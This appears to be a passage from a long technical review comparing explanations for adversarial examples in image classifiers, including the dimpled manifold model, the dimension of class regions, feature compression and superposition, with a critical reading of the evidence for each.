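Nakkiran's images do not show that ordinary attacks exploit mistakes of this kind. He concluded that the usual attack finds features but that bugs are also abundant, so whether an attack finds features or bugs depends on how it searches. Ilyas and colleagues replied that his images fit the trend they had reported, in which altered images that teach a new network little also transfer poorly between networks.

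Nakkiran's second example is a task with no fragile patterns. Every image is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip the network's prediction on almost every test image.

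A network that Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data was robust. To fit a wrong label, a network must classify one white image as "black" and its near-identical neighbours as "white", so its output has to change steeply over a tiny distance, which an attacker can exploit. The example shows that overfitting to wrong labels can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but the effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels, and Nakkiran did not show that it arises in the same way with photographs.

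### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues proposed a geometric account of how training could put a wrong class's decision region next to every photograph. They start from the common assumption that natural images lie on or near a surface, called the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel grids. The manifold's dimension is the number of independent ways a picture can vary and still look natural.

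The manifold can be pictured as a flat sheet halfway up a box, with images of cats and guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the network learns a boundary that lies almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than a vertical wall between the two groups. The network classifies everything above the boundary as "cat", including a vast number of images that don't look like anything. An attacker only has to push a cat a short way down, off the sheet, to turn it into "guacamole".

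"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes training as two phases. In the first, usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold and stays there. In the second, usually slower, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. Shallow dimples are easier to form than sharp folds, and they suffice if the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. That steepness is also why adversarial changes can be so small.

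The model gives reasons for several of the facts that any explanation has to fit:

- The change does not look like guacamole because the attacker moves perpendicular to the direction in which guacamole images lie.
- Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. The boundary then has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, which makes training harder and can cost clean accuracy.
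- Once the dimples are deep, the gradient points less steeply off the manifold. More of it runs along the manifold, where changes have a visible meaning.

The choice of norm also contributes to the noise-like appearance. Shamir and colleagues point out that an L∞ attack usually changes every pixel by the same amount, including background pixels that hardly matter. Changes from L2 attacks tend to follow the object's outline.

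Both phases were visible in experiments with two or three input dimensions. A small network's boundary first settled along the line or plane that held the data, then bent around individual points. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network cannot be drawn, so the researchers tracked its average distance from the test images. The distance fell rapidly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the two-phase account, but a short distance does not by itself show that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

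A more specific test is to measure the direction of the attacks. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They measured how much of each adversarial change lay along the manifold, and how much larger a change restricted to the manifold had to be to fool the classifier.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
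|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of the attack ÷ length of its part along the manifold | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio expected for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance without restriction | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |

The measurements show that networks are vulnerable in directions off the manifold, but they are weak evidence that the decision boundary lies along it. In the last row, attacks that stay on the manifold have to go about four to six times as far. If the network is roughly linear near the image, that figure should equal the ratio in the third row, and it nearly does. The ratios in the third row are close to or below what a random direction would give. Random directions also give large ratios, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional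 space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. A boundary that lay flat along the manifold should produce ratios well above the random ones, and only CIFAR-10 shows even a slight excess.

The model fits Nakkiran's result, since he described his attack as an attempt to step only off the manifold. It does not explain why other attacks transfer, which Shamir and colleagues called the main open problem. They see their account as largely compatible with non-robust features, which they associate with the directions off the manifold. The two accounts differ on adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues say it makes a network rely on different features, while Shamir and colleagues say the boundary stays largely the same and only its dimples deepen.

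### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found adversarial examples on the manifold, so leaving it cannot be the whole cause. They built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold with generative models.

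They first ran ordinary attacks on the letters, then searched the manifold for the point closest to each altered image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. As with the figures from Shamir and colleagues, a random change to a 784-pixel letter would give much the same result.

They then attacked the code from which the model generates an image, instead of the image's pixels. The resulting image stays on the manifold, or close to it where the model is only approximate. To count as adversarial, it must still belong to its original class according to the true distribution of images. They found such examples in every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were visibly meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

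Stutz and colleagues regard these examples as generalisation errors, natural-looking inputs that the network gets wrong because it has seen too few like them. More training data made them rarer, and training on them improved clean accuracy. More data did not change the same networks' robustness to ordinary attacks. The two kinds of error can therefore have different causes, and the dimpled manifold model could still be right about the errors that ordinary attacks cause.

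The work is also relevant to the claim that making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker shifts the weak inputs so far that the altered example is more likely to belong to the other class under the task's own distribution. Stutz and colleagues object that a classifier is not making an error if it changes its answer in that case.

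### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues look at the region of a single class instead of the boundary between two. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. A person's "cat" region would contain only pictures of cats, but a network's can also include other images that it classifies as cats with that probability.

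To sample this region, they proceed as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise, each value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the class.
3. Move any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to its edge.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probability passes 90%, and save the image.

They collected up to a million images in this way and estimated the dimension of the set with two measures.

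The participation ratio measures how evenly the images spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the set, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 9 and the others have 1 each, the result drops to 18²/90 = 3.6, because that one direction has half the total variance.

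The second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In a set of dimension d, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. On a line, it is more than twice as large half the time. In 20 dimensions, this happens about once in a million cases. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so for high-dimensional sets the method gives only a lower bound on d.

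| | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one class | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |

On ImageNet, the class regions of an ordinary network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learns to match images with written descriptions. They searched for images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as a natural image usually does. The images they found looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000.

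Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between people and networks "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. They explain adversarial examples by arguing that if the "cat" region fills almost the whole space, every dog and every truck lies close to it. Unlike some theorems, which derive the vulnerability from the fixed, high dimension of the image space, their explanation attributes it to the dimension of the region that the network learns, which training can reduce.

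### From dimension to distance

A toy model makes the link between dimension and distance precise. Replace the class region with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions and sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The 1/6 comes from two independent numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this difference, so each direction adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the point typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

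For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues drew the half-axes between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19. The squared distance from a random point to a ten-dimensional ellipsoid is then about 510, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. At 1,500 dimensions, the formula gives 262. At the full 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls to about 50 in their simulation, but the formula gives only about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

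Even a squared distance of 50 is far more than an attacker can cover. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3. The toy model explains why a region of higher dimension should be closer, but not why adversarial changes are too small to see.

The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. As they predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, and those regions were further from a random point. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, a twelfth of the ordinary network's but still some 25 times that of natural images. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

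The sampled images changed too. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. A network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for the classes where its ratio was between 80 and 140.

### Whether the starting noise inflates the result

Every sample begins as random noise, which already spreads evenly in all directions. The noise has a true participation ratio of 3,072, and an estimate from a million noise images would be about 3,063. Salvatore and colleagues report no figure for the noise itself, but their value for the ordinary network, about 3,060, is almost exactly what unaltered noise would give.

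We would expect this if the search barely changes the noise before the network becomes 90% confident. The participation ratio then mostly describes the starting points. If the search started from photographs, an ordinary network would probably reach 90% confidence after equally small changes, and the samples would still resemble photographs. Their participation ratio could be far lower, even though the network and the class are the same.

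A network's output changes continuously with the pixels, so if it is 95% confident about an image, it is still more than 90% confident about every image in a small ball around it. Strictly speaking, the region where confidence exceeds 90% therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the robust ones. Networks differ instead in how evenly the samples spread.

Salvatore and colleagues ran several checks that bear on the question:

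- They repeated the estimates with different sample sizes. For CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off near a million images. The nearest-neighbour estimate kept rising, but the order of the networks stayed the same. This rules out a shortage of samples as the reason for the ranking, but says nothing about the starting point.
- They gave CLIP a meaningless string of letters as a description. The dimension was about as high as for real descriptions, so the measure does not depend on the complexity of the concept.
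- They started the search from natural images of other classes and measured the distance to the "truck" region. Across networks, it closely tracked the distance from noise and was slightly shorter. They report only distances for this test, not dimensions.

The robust networks' samples start from the same noise but end with a participation ratio of about 250, so the starting point does not force a high value. The natural-image test also supports the claim that matters most for adversarial examples, that an ordinary network's class regions come close to photographs as well as to noise.

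The correlation between dimension and distance is weaker support than it seems, because the two partly measure the same thing. When the search moves only a short distance, the samples stay close to noise and their participation ratio stays high. Over a longer distance the samples can become more alike, which lowers the ratio.

The correlation between low dimension and robust accuracy has a similar problem. The search has to travel further when a network resists small changes, so a low dimension could be a consequence of robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. Training a network that way and then attacking it would directly test whether lowering the dimension makes it more robust.

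### Many directions at once

If wrong classes surround an image so closely, an attacker should have many ways to reach them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular changes could each fool a network.

The method treats the loss as linear near the image. Suppose a step along the gradient needs only a fraction α of the perturbation budget to cause an error. A full-budget step in another direction can then also cause an error, provided the direction is close enough to the gradient. The largest possible number of mutually perpendicular directions that meet this condition is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. If the budget is five times as large as necessary, α is 1/5 and there are 25 such directions.

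On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of about 44 directions per image for a simple fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. For convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, the average was about 15 directions, of which about 2 transferred. The budget is large for MNIST, an average change of about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so the counts would be lower for less visible attacks.

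The result rules out the idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets. A flat boundary close to the image would give the same count, so the result does not require a class region of unusual shape. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes high dimension and local linearity as two common explanations that can both be true. In the formula from Tramèr and colleagues, linearity gives the 1/α² and the dimension sets the upper limit.

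The same work helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, which the dimpled manifold model did not explain. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the boundaries of different models. Along the attack direction, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first network's. An attack with a budget of 5 easily crosses both. When the second network had undergone an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. The boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

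Close boundaries explain how an attack transfers, but not why separately trained models have boundaries so close together. The data seem to matter, since Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST in a way that stopped attacks from transferring between a linear and a quadratic model, although both remained vulnerable. Shared fragile features would also produce similar boundaries, so this evidence does not favour either view.

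### Networks that use too few directions

A research group at the University of Iowa argues that neural networks are vulnerable because they use only a small part of the information that separates the classes. Xie, Yi and colleagues first stated the idea in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019). Gao, Lu and colleagues worked it out mathematically in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024), which the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted for 2026.

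They compare a network with a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest known example, which they treat as the best possible classifier. For example, suppose the points (13, 1) and (−7, 1) in a plane belong to class A, and (7, −1) and (−13, −1) belong to class B. The second coordinate separates the classes perfectly, so a linear classifier can ignore the first and place its boundary where the second is zero. An attacker can then move any of the four points across the boundary by changing its second coordinate by just over 1.

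The nearest-example classifier is harder to fool than the linear one. The closest pair from different classes, (13, 1) and (7, −1), is about 6.3 apart, so an attacker has to move a point at least half that distance, or about 3.2. The linear classifier reduces the difference between the two points, (6, 2), to its second coordinate, 2.

The gap grows with dimension. In one of the theorems, each input is a random mixture of d hidden signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the last sign. A linear network that outputs the label exactly must ignore the other d − 1 signs, so it can use only one direction in the input. The last sign's contribution to the input has a length of about √d (about 55 for an input with 3,072 dimensions), but the part in that direction has a length of only about 1. An attack of constant size therefore fools the network, even though the distance between the classes grows with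 √d.

The proof covers linear networks on random data. For general networks, Gao and colleagues give an approximate argument based on the angle θ between the gradient and the direction to the nearest example of the other class. If the gradient has a similar size throughout, the change needed for the attack is only about cos θ times the change needed to fool the best classifier. In the four-point example, cos θ is 0.32, which matches the ratio of 1 to 3.2.

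Their experiments support this best in the setting of the theorem. They trained 50 linear networks on 12-dimensional inputs, and 20 classified all the training data correctly. In 18 of those 20, the weights also pointed roughly in the predicted direction. For these 18, the theory predicted an average robustness of 0.33 times the best possible, and they measured 0.36.

The tests on real images are small. For MNIST, the researchers edited five handwritten 7s until they looked like 1s and treated half the size of that edit as the change that would fool a person. The attacks succeeded with changes between 25% and 82% of that size. The predictions were close for four images, but for the fifth the prediction was 35% and the result was 82%. For ImageNet, they used four photographs of spaniels, with photographs of Afghan hounds as the other class. The attacks succeeded with changes of 6% to 8% of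 half the distance between the two photographs. Two predictions were close and two were too low, by factors of about 1.6 and 2.4. The researchers suggest that their attacks may not have found the smallest possible change. They leave broader data and network designs to future work.

"Root cause" is a strong claim for this evidence, and the group gave a short version the more careful title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. The choice of comparison also matters. No straight line could separate the four points with a margin of more than 1, so the weakness in that example comes from using a linear classifier at all, rather than from choosing a bad one. For photographs, no known nearest-example classifier comes close to human accuracy, so the best achievable robustness is unknown.

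In the University of Iowa's announcement (2026), Lu said that the vulnerability "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data". The paper argues that such features may be compressed parts of robust ones, so removing them from the data could be a mistake. In the four-point example, the second coordinate predicts the class perfectly, but an attacker with a budget of 1.5 can reverse it, so it is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. The Iowa group would keep it and add the first coordinate, because the two together separate the classes by a wider margin. Both groups describe the same weakness here but recommend different remedies.

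## The view that networks store too many features in too few dimensions

The Iowa group thinks networks are fragile because they use too few of the directions that separate the classes. Another explanation is that a network's layers have too few dimensions for the features they store. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and the layer's dimension is the length of that list. Researchers often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of activations, so that more fur moves the activations further along the fur direction. Features don't interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles, but a layer with 500 dimensions can have at most 500 directions that are all at right angles to each other.

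A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, call this superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, and several researchers think that attackers exploit this interference. If they are right, a network could be vulnerable because of how it stores features, even if the features themselves are robust.

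### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features, A, B and C. The most even arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, here −0.5. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activations extend along its direction. If the true strengths of the features are a, b and c, the readout of A is

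a − 0.5·b − 0.5·c.

If an image contains only A, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero (a step called a ReLU), which gives 1, 0 and 0, the correct answer. The arrangement fails only when features occur together. If A and B are both at 1, each has a readout of 0.5. But if each feature appears independently in 5% of images, two or more appear together in fewer than 1% of them, so the network can represent a third feature with few errors.

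An attacker can create the rare combination on purpose by leaving A at 1 and raising B and C by 0.2 each. The readout of A then falls to 0.8, although A itself has not changed. The readouts of B and C are still negative, so neither appears in the output. The directions of B and C add up to the opposite of A's direction, so inside this layer, adding equal amounts of both has the same effect as removing some of A.

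With many features, small interferences add up. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with A by 0.05, some positively and some negatively, which is typical for random directions in 400 dimensions. If an attacker changes each of these features by 0.01 and matches the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, the readout of A shifts by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5. With random signs, the typical shift is about 0.016. A network can learn to subtract a threshold from each readout that removes interference of 0.016, but this doesn't protect it against a shift of 0.5.

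The overlaps add up as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, but they carry no evidence about the label and exist only because the layer has too few dimensions. The attacker's advantage also depends on the norm. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to the features, the overlaps multiply the largest possible shift by √(1 + 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 1.9. A real attacker also cannot change features directly and has to find pixel changes that activate many of them slightly.

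### The first toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the link to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. When most features were nonzero at once, the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions. As the features became sparser (more often zero), the networks stored extra ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

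The researchers attacked these networks with changes of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data may not help, because superposition can be the best solution to this task even with unlimited data.

Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of this carries over to real networks, since other theories already explained adversarial examples without superposition. But they noted that the superposition explanation would fit several known facts. A robust network would have to give up some features, which would lower its accuracy. Its internal features should also be easier to interpret. And attacks could transfer between networks if the data determine how networks arrange their features.

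### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis, of the company Goodfire, extended these experiments to test whether superposition causes vulnerability. They trained 30 networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied the average share of active features from 100% down to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation was about 0.99 for the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had designed. The trend was the same for a more standard gradient attack, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs.

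This experiment changes superposition indirectly, by changing the sparsity of the data. Because this also changes the inputs under attack, sparsity could affect vulnerability in other ways, and the experiment can't show that superposition is the cause unless those are ruled out. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide superposition's effect rather than create a false one, because an attacker has fewer active features to work through when the data are sparse.

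To test whether robustness in turn reduces superposition, they trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. When they compared a robust network with an ordinary one, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training and also saw superposition fall, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

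Adversarial training therefore reduces superposition in these models. This doesn't show that less superposition makes them robust, because adversarial training may change other things too. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total amount.

### Measuring superposition in a real network

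In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can count how many the network stores. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured crowding indirectly with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The approximation should be less accurate when the layer's features are more crowded.

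Gorton and Lewis applied this to ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, in versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. At each limit, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and said they had no other hypothesis for the result.

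Another possible explanation is that the activations of a robust network vary in fewer ways. Any compression method would then reproduce them better, even if the features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations to a common size, but this doesn't remove a difference in how many ways they vary. Running an ordinary compression method on the same activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

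In the last stage of the network, the average number of active dictionary directions, measured over 100,000 images, rose from 126 on normal images to 351 under a many-step attack. This rise is expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly, but a one-step attack raised the average only to 128. Without a count for random noise of the same size, it is hard to tell whether the extra active features cause the error or are a side effect of unfamiliar inputs.

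Neither test changes the amount of superposition in ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to change it in a real network, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) got closer to a direct intervention by using a task in which they could control how crowded the features were. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes and computes a score for each class from that layer. Because the rule for the label is known, the researchers can recompute the correct label after an attack and discard changes to the input that altered it.

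For a linear network, they derived the best attack within an L2 budget. To raise the score of a target class t over that of the original class s, the change should be proportional to

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

W is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. An attacker should change each input in proportion to how much the direction W gives it overlaps with the difference between wₜ and wₛ. If class directions overlap, evidence for unrelated classes can help change the network's answer.

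Projected gradient descent found almost exactly these changes. Their cosine similarity to the formula, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes had a similarity of 0. But the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, and the attack follows gradients, so we would expect a close match with or without superposition.

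Changing the number of classes per dimension gives stronger evidence:

| | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

For this task, crowding causes the vulnerability, and the number of classes alone does not explain the fall. The network kept 87.2% robust accuracy with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, but only 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions. In a separate test with one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

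### A proposed reason for transfer

The best attack depends only on the overlaps between directions. Rotating the triangle of A, B and C leaves every overlap at −0.5, so two networks with the same triangle at different angles have the same weak points. Stevinson and colleagues proved this for their linear model and then asked what would make separately trained networks end up with the same arrangement.

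Their answer is correlation between features. Features that often occur together would often interfere, so training tends to place them where they interfere least. Stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements. The researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and tested attacks made for one network on another:

- With independent features, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred.
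- With features that tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred.
- With classes placed in a circle, so that neighbours often occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

Here the researchers changed the data and observed the effect on transfer, so the result is causal, although only for toy networks. There are some signs that larger networks also share arrangements of features. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues) reports that features which respond to several unrelated things carry over between language models with different architectures and training, but it does not cover attacks on images.

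One of Stevinson and colleagues' own results complicates the account. Image classifiers they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes in similar ways from run to run. But when they started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs, the resulting classifiers were nearly perfectly accurate, and the order of their class directions varied randomly between runs. Measuring whether attacks still transfer between these classifiers would be a direct test. If they do, shared overlaps in the last layer cannot be the reason.

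### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

For images, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and varied its width. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of the other eight classes. When the layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted these changes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

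Part of this agreement is built in, because the network computes every score from the same narrow layer. If an attack moves the activations from "truck" towards "car", the overlaps dictate what happens to the score for "horse". The correlation describes what an attack does in the last layer. It does not show that the network would resist attack if the overlaps were smaller, which the researchers' accuracy figures test more directly:

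| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with blur, noise and similar corruptions | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images rises with layer width but robust accuracy does not. The same figures also weaken the case for superposition as the main cause. Going from five classes per dimension to one raised robust accuracy by about two percentage points here, whereas going from four to one in the toy networks raised it from 11.1% to 98.7%.

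Superposition in earlier layers could still make these classifiers vulnerable, but the features there have no known labels, so the method cannot measure their overlaps. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, which may be superposition in some networks and something else in others.

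Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers that lacked the narrow layer, and increased weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. This reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary weight decay may create vulnerabilities, but they base this on the correlation rather than on a fall in robust accuracy.

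### Which features adversarial training drops

If adversarial training reduces superposition, a network must either spread its features out or store fewer of them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which happens in the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. At four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones. Elimadi chose those levels because the difference appeared there consistently, so the results do not show how general the difference is.

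He then built data in which he multiplied 30 features by 6 and labeled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labeled them non-robust. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels. With the two sparsest kinds of data, ordinary training dropped none.

The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack. It could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 for this data. That is about five times the largest value a weak feature can take and a sixth of the largest value of a strong one. The attacker can overwrite any weak feature completely, so the network gains little by storing it. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means that a feature is weak, rather than that it predicts a class but is easy to reverse. Elimadi calls his version of the definition an approximation.

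Even so, the experiment suggests a different order of events from the one Gorton and Lewis emphasise. Adversarial training may first make a network stop using fragile features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same dimensions. The fall in superposition would then be a by-product of becoming robust.

### Casper's assessment and the replies

Stephen Casper, who researches interpretability and adversarial attacks, wrote a review of the wider debate for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. He asked whether adversarial examples are features or bugs and concluded that they are mostly features. He thought superposition could make them bugs, as a side effect of efficient storage, but judged that the evidence on superposition moderately supported the features view. At the time, that evidence came mainly from the 2022 toy models.

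Casper objected that the toy result was only a correlation, and that a network with more features might be easier to attack because an attacker has more features to use. He also objected to the measure of features per dimension, because multiplying all the weights in many networks by a constant changes the measure without changing any classification. A reader replied that this objection does not apply to the toy model, because it uses the same weights to store and to reconstruct the features. Casper accepted the clarification, and the reader agreed that the measure does not carry over to other models.

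Casper relied most on an argument about network shape. If narrow layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters. He cited a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues that found the opposite.

Xander Davies disagreed in a comment. He saw no reason to expect more superposition in a narrow, deep network if it learns the same features with the same total number of neurons. He thought the toy models plausibly explained how adversarial examples could be bugs yet remain very common as models grow, and he was surprised by Casper's verdict. Casper answered that much depends on whether superposition describes a single layer or a whole network. He argued that a thinner layer must still pack more information into each neuron to represent the same amount, and that the 2022 study suggests this does not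 make a network less robust.

Neither cited a measurement of superposition in the networks that Huang and colleagues compared, so the study does not settle their disagreement. A deep, narrow network might spread its features over more layers without crowding any of them. Casper's first objection has weakened since then, because in Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, a network with more classes but more room was far more robust than one with fewer classes and less room.

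### A rival to fragile features or a mechanism for them

In some toy models, superposition is clearly a separate cause. Stevinson and colleagues' networks had no adversarial examples when given one dimension per class, so nothing in the data forced them to be vulnerable. In Casper's terms, the adversarial examples in the networks with fewer dimensions than classes are therefore bugs.

A readout that usually predicts the class but that an attacker can reverse through interference is still a useful, non-robust feature, because the definition of a feature includes any function of the image. It resembles Goh's mixed features, which combine a robust, useful part with a fragile part that carries no information about the label.

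The two views can also both be true. A network that relies on thousands of weak patterns has more to store, so its features are likely to overlap more. Elimadi's results fit this, since dropping the weak features also reduced the overlap. Superposition would then increase the damage an attacker can do to a network that already uses fragile patterns.

The superposition and non-robust-feature explanations conflict over the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. If an attack reaches the target class only through unrelated features that overlap with it, a new network trained on the altered images should learn little that helps it classify normal photographs. But the new network reached 43.7% accuracy on them, even when the visible content of its training images pointed to the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves,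 but they did not test this. Their explanation could work if related classes overlap most, and in Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers the direction for "cat" did lie closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. Interference between related classes would then carry real information about the label, and superposition would be one way a network comes to rely on fragile but informative patterns.

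## The view that robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn

Superposition and the geometry of decision regions describe what may be wrong with the networks that training produces. Theorists have also asked what a learner would need in order to find a robust classifier in the first place. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, distinguish four hypotheses:

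- No robust classifier exists for the task.
- A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes more examples than people have collected.
- The examples are sufficient, but no efficient algorithm can find the classifier.
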